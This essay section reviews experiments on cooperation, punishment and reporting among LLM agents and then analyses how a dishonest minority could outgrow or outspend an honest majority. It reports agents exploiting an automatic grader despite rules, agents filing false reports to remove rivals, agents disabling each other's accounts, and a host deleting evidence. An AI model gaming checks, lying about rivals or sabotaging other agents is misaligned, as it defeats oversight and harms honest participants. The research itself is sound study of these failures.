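Piedrahita and colleagues had groups of seven agents play the public goods game for 15 rounds, with all seven running on the same model. In each round, an agent first chose between a group with sanctions and a group without. Members of the group with sanctions received 20 extra tokens, which they could keep or spend. Each token spent either gave another member one token or took three away. Agents could see what others had done but could not talk, and the prompts did not give them a goal. The results for people come from an earlier experiment with a similar design.

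| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Choices of the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Contributions of 5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 | near 0% (final rounds) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 30% |
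| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 69% |

The models that reason at length before answering contributed less than the others. Every model rewarded more often than it punished, whereas people punished more often. This difference is weak evidence on whether models will pay to punish a defector, because the four models without extended reasoning had no serious free-riders to punish. Free-riders were common with o1-mini, but its agents mostly chose the group where nobody could punish them. The figures for o1-preview and o3-mini at high reasoning also come from a single run each.

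Zhu and colleagues dispute the idea that reasoning makes models less cooperative. In their donation game, the recipient can broadcast a message about the donor to everyone. Without these messages, none of the four reasoning models they tested ever helped. With them, DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner helped in 100 percent of rounds, o4-mini in 98 percent, Kimi-K2 in 73 percent and Qwen3-235B in 69 percent. When they lowered γ to 0.1, where theory predicts that helping no longer benefits the donor, the rates for DeepSeek and o4-mini fell to 0 and 1 percent. These two models seem to help when it is in their interest, which makes them rational rather than honest agents. The same self-interest could explain the low contributions in Piedrahita and colleagues' game, where agents got new identifiers every round and so could not build a reputation.

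Zhu and colleagues also added two colluders that never helped anyone, praised each other and falsely criticized the rest. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the colluders. They compared the gossip with their own experience and gradually stopped helping the pair. However, there were only two colluders, and honest gossip was free. A recipient already knows whether the donor helped, while a seller has to buy a competitor's kettle to find out whether it boils in ten seconds.

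*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that did have to pay to punish. Eight agents running on Llama 3 shared restaurant bills and could order a cheap meal or an expensive one. Each agent's prompt assigned it a strategy, such as cooperating without punishing, or punishing both defectors and agents that failed to punish them. Agents tended to copy strategies that earned more. When the prompts did not state what punishment cost, agents that defected until somebody punished them took over by the second of ten rounds. When a punishment cost its target three or six times as much as the punisher, the punishing strategies reduced the number of defectors or eliminated them. Because there were only six runs and the researchers wrote the strategies, the study mainly confirms that the models can play the roles in Boyd and Richerson's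 theory.

*Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami, 2024) studied groups of seven GPT-4 agents. Each agent took a test honestly or cheated for about 30 extra points, then discussed the results with the others. Any agent could pay 20 points to take 90 from another. The paper reports that the agents developed metanorms against letting cheats go unpunished, but in the cases it describes in detail, the agents enforced a norm that protected cheating. In two of ten runs with agents prompted to be bold and vengeful, nearly everyone cheated, and the group punished those who punished cheating, for disrupting order. In two other runs, cheats retaliated on behalf of fellow cheats.

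Models also differ in how well they use punishment. Anagnou and Salge describe an experiment in which Vallinder and Hughes let agents use costly punishment in a resource-sharing game. Agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet punished sparingly and did somewhat better than without punishment, while agents running on Gemini 1.5 Flash punished too much and lost resources.

Anagnou and Salge object that the experimenters decide what is at stake in all such games. Vallinder and Hughes told their agents to maximise their units. Piedrahita and colleagues did not, but their prompts named the public goods game and explained its payoffs, and a model was probably trained on text about that game. The outcomes then largely follow from the payoffs. A deployed purchasing agent might instead be told to "get a good deal" while its training also inclines it to be helpful to the supplier's agent, and neither aim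 is scored. Anagnou and Salge propose comparing tasks that have stated payoffs with tasks that leave the model to decide what matters. They also advise measuring what agents do after a punishment, since an agent may apologise and carry on as before.

The objection is weaker for the marketplace, where sellers have an explicit payoff in sales. The age of the models is a bigger limitation. The newest models in these games date from 2025, and later ones may not behave like either DeepSeek-V3.1 or GPT-4o-mini, since those two already differ from each other.

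### Agents trained to enforce

Developers could try to avoid the incentive problem by training agents to punish violations no matter how much they lose by it. A successfully trained agent would not free-ride on other enforcers, but its owner would still bear the losses and could switch to an agent that punishes less.

The rule for copying strategies in Warnakulasuriya and colleagues' simulation gives an idea of how competition might affect such agents. An agent that earns π_A adopts the strategy of another that earns π_B with probability:

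1 / (1 + e^(−β(π_B − π_A)))

β measures how strongly agents respond to differences in earnings. Suppose that owners follow this rule with β = 1, and that enforcing the norm costs a seller 2 tokens a round. Then an owner whose agent enforces the norm has an 88 percent chance of copying one whose agent only follows it, and the reverse has a 12 percent chance. If violations are so rare that enforcing costs 0.1 tokens a round, the chances are 52 and 48 percent. Owners would therefore give up enforcement fastest when there are many cheats to punish. When cheats are rare, owners would give it up slowly, possibly without anyone noticing until the cheats came back.

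A marketplace that collects fines could pass part of the money to the seller who reported the violation, whereas in the public goods game the 15 tokens taken from a defector disappear. If the payment covers the cost of reporting, even rational sellers will report. They may also report innocent competitors, so somebody has to check the evidence before the marketplace pays.

Alternatively, the marketplace could require every seller to use an agent trained to enforce the norm, so that no owner could save money by choosing a different one. An owner could still save money by retraining the agent to ignore violations, so the marketplace would have to keep testing the agents, perhaps with the same planted false claims. But an agent that learned to recognise the tests could report only the planted claims and ignore real violations.

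## Experiments with AI agents that report and punish each other

The second half of premise 6 is that sanctions hit the right targets. Agents willing to report cheats may still report the wrong sellers, and if a report can get a seller removed, defectors can use reports against honest competitors. Ye and Steinhardt tested how often AI agents do this and which rules limit the damage.

### False reports as a way to compete

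Their simulations last up to 15 rounds. Agents compete for rewards under a set of norms, and any agent can report any other. Reporting is free, so second-order free-riding is hardly a temptation. An agent that the system removes earns nothing from then on. There are three environments:

- **Marketing.** Groups of 16, 32 or 64 agents post advertisements under norms that include a ban on deceptive claims. In each round, 64 simulated users vote for their favourite post, and each vote earns the agent a point.
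- **Chatbots.** Agents answer the same request in pairs, and five simulated users choose the better answer. The norms forbid harmful or deceptive answers, among other things.
- **Fishing.** Between 4 and 20 agents share a lake with 3,000 fish, and each may catch up to 100 per round. The fish that remain reproduce, but if fewer than 100 are left, the fishery closes for everyone.

Half of the agents in each group were good and half were bad, so there was no honest majority. Ye and Steinhardt made the bad agents by fine-tuning an open model, Qwen3-Next-80B, on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code. The examples were unrelated to the three environments or to reporting. The good agents received the same amount of training on good advice and secure code. Both kinds had instructions to follow the norms and report violations.

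The bad agents broke the norms far more often than the good ones, and in the marketing and chatbot environments, a much larger share of their reports was false. Some gave their motive in their written reasoning, including one that reported an agent with a similar product because "it's always good to eliminate competition". This makes sense as a strategy because the 64 users' votes average two per agent when there are 32 marketing agents, and four if half of the agents disappear. Earlier research had found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated tasks. Here the effect extended to misusing the system meant to restrain the agents. Agents built on another model, GPT-OSS-120B, did the same.

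In the fishing environment, the same fine-tuned agents filed mostly accurate reports. A marketer gains customers by removing any rival, honest or not, but a fisher gains most by removing those who overfish, so even a selfish fisher has good reason to report them and not the others. The lake can replace at most 225 fish per round, or about 11 for each of 20 agents. If all 20 take the maximum of 100 fish each, the fishery closes in the second round of fishing.

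This protection disappeared with more reckless bad agents, which Ye and Steinhardt created by prompting rather than fine-tuning. The mildest prompt was an instruction to win at all costs, with no mention of reports. In the fishing environment, these agents filed false reports far more often than the fine-tuned ones. When every report led to removal, the simulations ended after three rounds because too few agents were left. The kettle marketplace resembles the marketing environment more than the fishing one, because removing an honest competitor from the marketplace is just as profitable as removing a cheat.

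### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared five mechanisms for deciding what happens after a report:

- **Naive** removes every agent that another agent reports.
- **Checked** first sends the report to a verifier, a small language model that reads the norms, the reporter's reason and the accused agent's visible actions in the last three rounds. It removes the accused only if the verifier finds a clear violation.
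- **Backfire** works like Checked, but removes the reporter if the verifier rejects the report.
- **RepVote** gives each agent a reputation based on its past reports. A report adds the reporter's reputation to the accused agent's suspicion score. Once the score reaches two thirds, the verifier examines the case and the score returns to zero.
- **EscRepVote** works like RepVote, but each false report costs the reporter more than the one before.

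With the fine-tuned bad agents, Naive removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones in the marketing and chatbot environments. Checked filters out many false reports, but a liar whose report fails can try again without penalty. If the verifier has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly convicting an innocent agent each time, a defector that reports the same competitor in all 15 rounds has a 54 percent chance of getting it removed. Backfire prevents these repeated attempts, but it also removes an honest agent for a single mistaken report.

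The reputation mechanisms use a formula that depends on v, the number of an agent's reports that the verifier has confirmed, and f, the number that it has rejected:

reputation = (2 + v) / (3 + v + penalty)

An agent with no record has a reputation of two thirds, so its report is enough to trigger a check. Ye and Steinhardt analysed three penalties:

- Symmetric (RepVote): f
- Asymmetric: kf
- Escalating (EscRepVote): k(1 + 2 + … + f), or kf(f + 1)/2

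The penalty factor k is normally 3. Suppose a seller has filed five valid reports and five false ones.

| | Symmetric | Asymmetric | Escalating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 5 | 15 | 45 |
| Reputation | 7/13 = 0.54 | 7/23 = 0.30 | 7/53 = 0.13 |
| Reports at this reputation needed to trigger a check | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Valid reports needed to make up for five false ones | 10 | 30 | 90 |

Under the symmetric rule, a defector can keep a good reputation by mixing false reports with true ones. If it files 300 reports, up to 100 can be false without its reputation falling below two thirds. The limit is 42 under the asymmetric rule and only 9 under the escalating rule. Ye and Steinhardt prove that under the escalating rule, the reputation of any agent that keeps filing a fixed share of false reports, however small, eventually falls to zero.

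The proof applies to honest agents too. After 20 reports, an honest seller that is wrong one time in ten has 18 valid reports, two false ones and a reputation of exactly two thirds. Its reputation falls to 0.36 after 100 reports and 0.06 after 1,000. The formula counts only right and wrong reports, so it gives this seller the same reputation as a defector that lies one time in ten. Under the asymmetric rule, the honest seller would keep a reputation of about 0.75 indefinitely. This problem has little time to develop in a 15-round simulation, but a marketplace that runs for years would probably need to let old mistakes expire.

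### No mechanism wins everywhere

Ye and Steinhardt tested the mechanisms in 12 settings, pairing each of the three environments with four kinds of bad agent, the fine-tuned kind and three prompted kinds. They scored each mechanism by how many violators and innocent agents it removed over the rounds. Removing agents at random would score 1, and higher scores are better.

| Mechanism | Marketing, fine-tuned | Chatbots, fine-tuned | Fishing, fine-tuned | Chatbots, told to abuse reports | Best in | Lowest score |
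|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 | 0 settings | 0.74 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.36 | 2 settings | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 6.83 | 5 settings | 0.72 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.62 | 1 setting | 1.25 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.83 | 4 settings | 1.77 |

Backfire had the lowest score in the whole experiment but the highest in the chatbot environment. It removes bad agents that flood the system with false reports, but when bad agents lie less often, it removes too many good agents for honest mistakes or because the verifier wrongly rejected their reports. EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings, so it is the safer choice for an operator who doesn't know what kind of defectors to expect. It also used less of the verifier's time than Checked in eight settings.

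Small differences between the scores mean little. In another test with four runs per setting, EscRepVote scored 3.40 in the marketing environment with fine-tuned agents, compared with 2.76 over eight runs in the main experiment. That test also varied the penalty factor k. The usual value of 3 did best in six of nine settings, but in one of the others the scores were 4.43, 3.13, 6.61 and 3.64 as k rose from 1 to 7, which looks like chance.

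The results show that a system can do better than chance using reports from a population in which half the agents are dishonest. However, the majority does not enforce the norms, because the agents never vote on guilt and their reputations only determine which cases a central verifier examines. A false report removes an innocent agent only if the verifier gets the case wrong, so the system depends on a verifier that the defectors do not control.

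The experiment also didn't include sophisticated attacks on the verifier. Two of the prompts told bad agents to make their reports look reasonable, but none told them to exploit weaknesses in the language model judging the reports. The verifier reads text written by both the accuser and the accused, so a capable defector could tailor a report or an advertisement to mislead it. The verifier could judge an advertisement's wording but couldn't test the product, for example to check how fast a kettle boils. Identities were also fixed, whereas in an open marketplace a seller with a reputation of 0.13 could register under a new name and start again at 0.67.

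### A swarm in which the objectors outnumbered the cheats

In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, reports reached something that could act on them, but reports from a group of agents at Google DeepMind did not. *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* describes these 100 agents, which ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and had to prove 71 mathematical statements in a form a computer can check. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the researchers wanted to see how the agents would collaborate and had not planned to test whether they would cheat.

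The agents could post on a public board and send one another private messages. An automatic grader checked their proofs. The first agent whose proof passed locked the problem permanently, and the system copied the proof into a library that everyone could read. The instructions forbade any attempt to bypass the grader and warned that the organisers would detect it and give no credit.

In the first 57 minutes, the agents solved 37 problems honestly. Then one of them found a way to get worthless proofs accepted. Other agents came across these proofs in the library, worked out the trick and copied it. Within 27 minutes, the remaining 34 problems were gone. The agents fell into four groups:

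| Group | Agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9 | Used the trick despite the rules |
| Converts | 5 | Hesitated or refused at first, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24 | Refused to use it and objected |
| Unaware | 62 | Never noticed and went on working |

The whistleblowers acted without instructions and gained nothing. One audited the library, warned three others privately, demanded disqualifications and stopped working on proofs in protest. Another confirmed that the trick worked, declined to use it, posted a public warning and left the simulation. Others asked the organisers to take credit away from the agents that cheated and reopen the problems. Their actions are good evidence for the first half of premise 6, since they gave up time and possible successes to enforce a rule. They also count as honest agents, because using the trick would have benefited them.

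Among the agents that noticed the cheating, objectors outnumbered cheats 24 to 14 but had no effect on the outcome. They could not dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise the agent that submitted it. Their complaints went to a feedback channel that nobody monitored. The boycott may even have helped the cheats, because they had fewer rivals and needed nothing from the agents that stopped work.

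The competition also put honest agents at a disadvantage. The cheats took a problem every 48 seconds on average, and an honest agent halfway through a proof lost all its work when another agent locked the problem. As in selfish mining, the cheats gained by making other agents' work worthless. The converts who joined them acted rationally, though dishonestly. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) quotes the paper's explanation that the converts gave in after they saw false proofs pass without consequences, concluded that the warning was a bluff, and watched cheats overtake them with a fraction of the effort. One convert wrote, "I need to accelerate my cheating speed now!"

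The Next Web reports that the same behaviour appeared in several independent runs, so the cheating was not a one-off. The numbers of objectors and cheats may be harder to generalise, because all the agents ran on one model. At least one whistleblower also suspected that the organisers were testing it, which could have encouraged it to object.

### Ostrom's graduated sanctions

The DeepMind researchers do not think repairing the grader would be enough, because persistent agents would look for the next flaw. They treat the library as a commons, a resource that many people share and anyone can spoil, and draw on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's studies of communities that manage their own fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems. The communities that last tend to use graduated sanctions, which start with a mild penalty and become harsher if the offence is serious or repeated. A mild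 first penalty does little harm to someone wrongly accused and gives a real offender a reason to return to the rules.

For the swarm, the researchers recommend "graduated sanctioning and conflict-resolution" through tools that the agents can use. For example, an agent might lose credit for the problem after its first false proof, be suspended for an hour after its second and be removed from the swarm after its third. EscRepVote applies a similar principle to false reports but removes an agent after a single confirmed violation of the norms. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that reduced visibility or temporary suspension could replace removal when the evidence is ambiguous, though milder penalties deter less.

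Graduated sanctions can be too slow when cheating spreads quickly. The 14 cheats needed only 2.4 false proofs each, on average, to take all 34 problems, so many of them might never have reached the third penalty. The swarm would also have needed a way to stop or undo the damage immediately, such as reopening a problem as soon as an agent disputed its proof. But cheats could then reopen solved problems by disputing honest proofs, so the tool would need some protection against false reports, perhaps a reputation rule like Ye and Steinhardt's.

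### Noticing in time

An honest agent that doesn't know about a violation can't help punish it. If the 62 unaware agents had learned of the cheating and objected at the same rate as the 38 that noticed, about 39 more would have objected, for a total of 63. That would have been a clear majority, but four short of the 67 votes a group of 100 needs to tolerate 33 liars.

Every agent could read the library containing the false proofs, so the problem was inattention rather than secrecy. Ye and Steinhardt had the same problem in early trials of the chatbot environment, where agents concentrated on writing good answers and overlooked even obvious violations by their opponents. They changed the prompt to remind agents to consider, before each answer, whether their last opponent had broken a norm. Marketplace software could easily issue such reminders. It could also delay a sanctioned seller's next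 sale or hold a disputed payment, which would give slower agents time to look at the evidence.

For a group to become aware of a defection, its members must also believe the agent that reports it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual members favoured the right one. After a discussion, the majority chose correctly about 85 percent of the time in groups running on Claude Mythos 5, but only 17 to 36 percent of the time with other models. A single agent that had all the facts was nearly always right. An agent with evidence of a defection could therefore be outvoted by agents that lack that evidence.

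Telling agents to trust lone witnesses more would make them easier to deceive. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle catch the liar by comparing them. As the lies became more frequent, accuracy stayed near 85 percent for Mythos 5 but fell to 62 percent for some weaker models. Mythos 5 did best in both experiments, so more capable models may be better at both listening to a lone witness and spotting a liar. Simply telling weaker models to be more trusting or more suspicious can't make them better at both.

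### Who checks the reports

In some teams, agents review one another's work, but operators tend not to let them make the final decision. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source software projects for security flaws and review one another's findings. A separate arbiter agent then decided which findings were new and valid. The team running on Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that produced a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. A grader checked the proofs, as in the DeepMind swarm, but a classifier also examined every command and file edit before it ran, and a monitor reviewed the agents' actions afterwards.

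Checking reports is easier when one company owns all the agents. In a marketplace with many owners, the operator that checks the reports may also own some of the sellers. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) simulated a town of ten agents that ran on xAI's model Grok and could commit crimes such as theft and intimidation. In one of the paper's studies, the agents belonged to three organisations, one of which ran the platform, kept the only record of what happened and judged every complaint.

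When the host was honest, there were no crimes, because its software blocked them. Hyland-Wood and colleagues then programmed it to cheat. It let its own agents commit crimes, deleted the evidence and filed false complaints against agents of the other two organisations. Over five runs, its agents committed 71 crimes. The host rejected all 42 complaints about them and upheld all 55 of its own false ones. The victims complained more on the second day than on the first, but no agent proposed removing any of the host's agents, although the rules allowed it and the other organisations' six agents outnumbered the host's four.

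Having the organisations share the checking solved this problem. When each kept its own copy of a signed record, and complaints needed confirmation from organisations other than the accused agent's, none of the same 55 false complaints succeeded. However, two of the three researchers designed the record-keeping protocol, and the simulated host did not try to attack it. The result is therefore stronger evidence for shared checking in general than for this protocol.

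### When punishment does not deter

Correct verdicts achieve little if the sanction doesn't change what the offender does. In another study of the same town, the software did not block crimes. Victims and witnesses could report them from anywhere, and an offender lost points that affected its pay if a report was proven. Five runs used the signed record as proof and five relied on witnesses. The record could prove 92 percent of reports, compared with 42 percent for witnesses. There were 118 crimes in the runs with the record and 154 in the runs with witnesses.

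The most active criminal, an agent called Anchor, kept committing crimes despite being sanctioned. Its profile asked it to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its reasoning it treated a report as more of that conflict. Anchor committed 86 percent of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time between a sanction and the offender's next crime was one hour of simulated time. The other agents committed 11 crimes with the signed record and 28 without it, which suggests that they did respond. However, their prompt also told them that every reported crime would be proven, so the warning alone may have caused the drop.

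Even an agent that cared about points had an incentive to commit crimes. Intimidation earned 80 points and a proven report took away 210, but agents reported only about a third of crimes. Even if every report had been proven, the expected penalty would have been about 69 points. It would have exceeded the gain if agents had reported at least 39 percent of crimes, or if the penalty for a proven report had been above 240 points. But reporting was risky. Across the ten runs, offenders committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them.

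Removing an offender works regardless of its goals, because an agent can't offend again once it is out of the system, but a fine works only if the agent wants to keep what the fine takes away. If a seller's owner has told it to cause trouble, as Anchor's has, the marketplace would have to remove the seller or fine the owner.

Punishment can also fail to increase cooperation among AI agents. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tested language models in the public goods game with and without punishment. In the original experiment with people, the option to punish raised contributions in the last round by about 12 tokens. With models of every size tested, it lowered them slightly, and agents that contributed more received more punishment. This is the opposite of what premise 6 requires, though the agents punished one another directly, without the verifier that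 made Ye and Steinhardt's better mechanisms work.

Agents that have real power over one another but no procedure for settling disputes can do much worse. In an Anthropic experiment, three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, without knowing about the other two. They soon assumed that the others were sabotaging them. Some disabled the others' accounts, and some wrote programs that repeatedly shut down the others' work. The agents they punished were only following their own instructions. Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking out the rest or did not end at all. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out and then let them back in.

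## Unequal resources and unequal growth

A conviction stops a cheat only if the cheat can't ignore it. Premise 7 is therefore that the honest majority has more power than the defectors and keeps it. Ninety sellers out of a hundred may still have a minority of the computers, the money or the capacity for force. For AI agents, force means being able to shut others down, block their payments or overload their servers, and to withstand the same treatment. Suppose each honest seller runs one server and each defector runs twenty. With one vote per owner, the honest sellers win the verdict by 90 to 10, but they then have to enforce it with 90 servers against 200.

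In digital currencies, a few participants often control much of the power. *Double-Spend Counterattacks* (Moroz, Aronoff and colleagues, 2020) reports that four pool operators controlled a majority of Bitcoin's mining power in February 2020, and two controlled a majority of Ethereum's. However, pool operators often don't own the machines. When the pool Ghash.io passed 51 percent of Bitcoin's power in 2014, its users threatened to leave, and it promised never to exceed 40 percent. A defector depends on the owner's consent in the same way only if it rents its servers rather than running its own data centre.

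Outsiders can also overpower an honest majority. Bitcoin Cash is a smaller currency that uses the same kind of mining as Bitcoin. According to Moroz and colleagues, one of the larger Bitcoin mining pools could have switched to Bitcoin Cash and brought more than three times the mining power of the entire Bitcoin Cash network. Similarly, the honest sellers could hold 90 percent of the power inside the marketplace and still be weaker than one large company outside it.

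### Can the majority copy the minority?

Having more resources helps only if the majority can use them as effectively as the defectors can. Paul Christiano named this condition in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), which concerns unaligned AIs, meaning AIs whose goals conflict with people's. The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that gains them about as much influence. That influence must be flexible, meaning useful for many goals, because people don't yet know everything they will want.

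The name comes from game theory, where a "strategy-stealing" argument proves that the second player in certain symmetric games can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could copy it. If all 100 sellers in the marketplace have equal resources, the ninety honest sellers can form nine groups of ten, each as large as the defectors' group. If the defectors find a better way to expand, the nine groups can copy it. By symmetry, each of the ten groups can then expect a tenth of future trade, so the honest sellers keep 90 percent on average. They may do better if they work together to shut the defectors down.

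This reasoning has several conditions:

- The honest side has tools as good as the defectors', including AIs that are equally capable and actually work for it.
- It finds out what the defectors are doing, and understands it, in time to respond.
- It is willing to do the same, or something equally effective.
- Neither side is much easier to hurt than the other.

The theorems that inspired the argument cover only narrow kinds of game, so most of the debate is about whether these conditions hold.

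Attack may be cheaper than defence. Suppose that a dollar spent on attack destroys five dollars of the other side's property. Defectors with $10 million spend half of it and destroy $25 million of the honest sellers' $90 million. The honest sellers retaliate, spending $1 million to destroy the defectors' last $5 million. They now own everything that is left, but that is only $64 million of the original $100 million. The usual reply to this objection is that defectors who foresee this outcome have no reason to attack. This holds only if the honest sellers survive the first attack and know who carried it out. If a dollar of attack destroyed twenty dollars, the defectors could destroy all $90 million with the same $5 million.

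Threats favour whoever has less to lose. An AI could threaten to kill people, and if it is harder to destroy than they are, they may have no equally frightening threat to make in return. A seller facing certain removal could similarly threaten to publish its customers' data. The majority can respond by threatening something the defector values. The prospect of losing its resources can deter an agent that wants more, but not one that expects to lose them anyway.

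Defectors can also prepare in secret, so that the honest side starts copying them late. A larger group can put more resources into looking for hidden preparations. If it still starts late, it may lose only a few percentage points when the defectors' advantage is faster growth, but it could lose everything when the advantage is a surprise attack.

Careful agents refuse some strategies. Honest sellers won't invent reviews, and a cautious owner won't run an untested agent. They don't need to use these strategies if they can gain as much in another way, for example by building a reputation that attracts customers. This works less well where customers can't tell honest sellers from dishonest ones.

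In the discussion below Christiano's essay, Wei Dai also argued that an AI that defers to its user will respect the user's mistakes, and that people can't copy a strategy that is too subtle for them to understand. Christiano answered that users don't need to choose the strategy, because they could ask their AI to make money and ensure that they stay in control of it. Wei Dai objected that Christiano's case for the safety of such AIs had relied on much narrower requests. Christiano replied that he had meant what users would want on reflection, and that a still more capable AI would help train the one people use. Owners in the marketplace face the same trade-off. An owner who tells an agent to earn as much as the defectors do, by whatever means it finds, can check less of what the agent does than with a narrower request, and may end up with another defector.

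Christiano also worried that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. The majority's share could then shrink without any attack, as it would if investors chose to move their money from honest sellers to the ten with the highest profits.

### When the defectors grow faster

Where copying fails, the two sides may grow at different rates. A simple way to follow this is to use the defectors' odds, which are their share of resources divided by everyone else's share. If the defectors grow at a rate d per year and the majority at a rate m, then:

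next year's odds = this year's odds × (1 + d) / (1 + m)

Suppose that the defectors start with 10 percent of resources and grow them by 60 percent a year, while the majority grows its resources by 40 percent. The ratio of the defectors' resources to the majority's starts at 1/9 and is multiplied by 1.6/1.4, or about 1.143, every year. The defectors hold one third of all resources when this ratio reaches 1/2, which is 4.5 times its starting value and takes ln 4.5 / ln 1.143, or about 11 years. They hold half when the ratio reaches 1, which is nine times its starting value and takes about 16 years.

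| Defectors' growth | Majority's growth | Years from 10% to one third | Years from 10% to one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | never | never |
| 45% | 40% | 43 | 63 |
| 60% | 40% | 11 | 16 |
| 100% | 40% | 4 | 6 |
| 60% | 35% | 9 | 13 |

If votes are proportional to resources, defectors can block verdicts once they hold more than a third of the resources, and win simple votes once they hold more than half. The honest sellers might not feel that they are losing, because after 16 years of 40 percent annual growth they have about 218 times as much as they started with.

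Defectors could grow faster because they spend no resources on enforcement, can skip testing, and keep whatever they gain from cheating. Selfish mining shows that cheating can be profitable even for a group well short of a majority. Where capable agents are cheap to copy, defectors can also quickly spend their profits on more copies.

A growth advantage seldom lasts for 16 years, though. A seller that takes over a market runs out of new customers, and competitors learn its methods. If the honest sellers learn the defectors' methods after three years and match their growth rate, the defectors' share stops growing at about 14 percent. The strategy-stealing assumption can therefore fail for a while without much harm, but only if the majority eventually catches up.

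### What enforcement does to growth

Enforcement costs money that the honest sellers could have invested. If it lowers their growth from 40 to 35 percent and doesn't slow the defectors, the defectors' share reaches half in year 13 instead of year 16. Enforcement is better than doing nothing only if it cuts the defectors' growth from 60 percent to below about 54 percent, and it has to cut that growth to 35 percent to stop their share from rising.

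Fines can do this directly. If the majority still grows by 40 percent a year and the defectors by 60 percent, taking 12.5 percent of the defectors' resources at the end of each year cancels their advantage, because 1.6 × 0.875 = 1.4. If the fines go to the honest sellers instead of disappearing, 11.25 percent is enough to hold the defectors at a tenth of all resources.

A single large sanction only delays the defectors. Halving their resources at no cost to the majority sets them back by about five years, whenever it happens. But enforcement usually costs something, which makes early sanctions better. Suppose the majority has to spend a dollar for every dollar it takes away. At the start, when the defectors have $10 million and the majority $90 million, halving the defectors' resources costs the majority $5 million, or less than 6 percent of its own. After ten years it costs about $550 million,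 or 21 percent. This spending reduces the majority's gain to 4.8 years for the early sanction and 3.4 years for the late one.

Losses from mistaken sanctions compound in the same way. If an innocent seller loses half its resources in the first year and then grows as fast as everyone else, ten years later it will still be half the size it would have been. Defectors that use false reports against young competitors therefore gain more than the initial damage suggests. The case for early sanctions is strongest where the evidence is good, or where the marketplace can repay a wrongly sanctioned seller for both the original loss and the lost growth.

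### The price of a majority

Defectors don't have to wait until they outgrow the majority if they can buy or rent enough power for a day. Budish asks what it costs to prevent this in a system like Bitcoin, which anyone can join anonymously. The argument has three steps:

1. Miners keep joining until their costs use up the rewards. What the honest miners spend on each block therefore equals the reward for that block.
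2. An attacker has to outspend the honest miners for as long as the attack lasts. Attacking is unprofitable only if this costs more than the attacker would gain.
3. The rewards the system pays over the length of an attack must therefore be large compared with what an attacker could gain, and the system has to pay them all the time, whether or not anyone attacks.

In Budish's main example, an attacker spends an hour making payments, waits another hour to receive the goods, and then replaces the public chain with one that omits the payments. The cheapest version of this attack uses 59 percent of all the computing power and costs as much as the honest miners spend on 20 blocks. To make the attack unprofitable, the reward for each block must be at least 5 percent of the possible gain. With a new block every ten minutes, securing the system would cost about $2.6 trillion a year against a $1 billion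 attack, and as much as the world produced in 2023 against a $40 billion attack.

Suppose votes in the marketplace follow computing power, and anyone who controls most of that power for a day can steal $1 million. The honest sellers would have to spend more than $1 million a day on computing power, or $365 million a year. If the marketplace grew until there was $2 million to steal, they would have to spend twice as much.

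Budish compares this with a bank that relies only on its guards. An ordinary bank needs few guards because robbers also face the police and prison. One police force can protect many banks, and a credible threat of punishment costs little if it deters crime. In a 2016 passage that Budish quotes, Buterin similarly complained that Bitcoin's defenders have no advantage because they must spend a dollar for every dollar that an attack costs.

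Even this may overstate the cost of an attack, because a successful attacker also collects the rewards for the blocks it adds. Moroz and colleagues derive the net cost as:

(κ + Δ) × e × p

Here κ is the proportion by which the attacker's demand drives up the rent for computing power, Δ is the proportion by which the currency loses value, e is the number of blocks the payee waits, and p is the reward per block. With a reward of $250,000, a wait of six blocks, a 5 percent rise in rents and a 10 percent fall in the currency, an attack costs $225,000, but it costs nothing if neither rents nor the currency's value changes.

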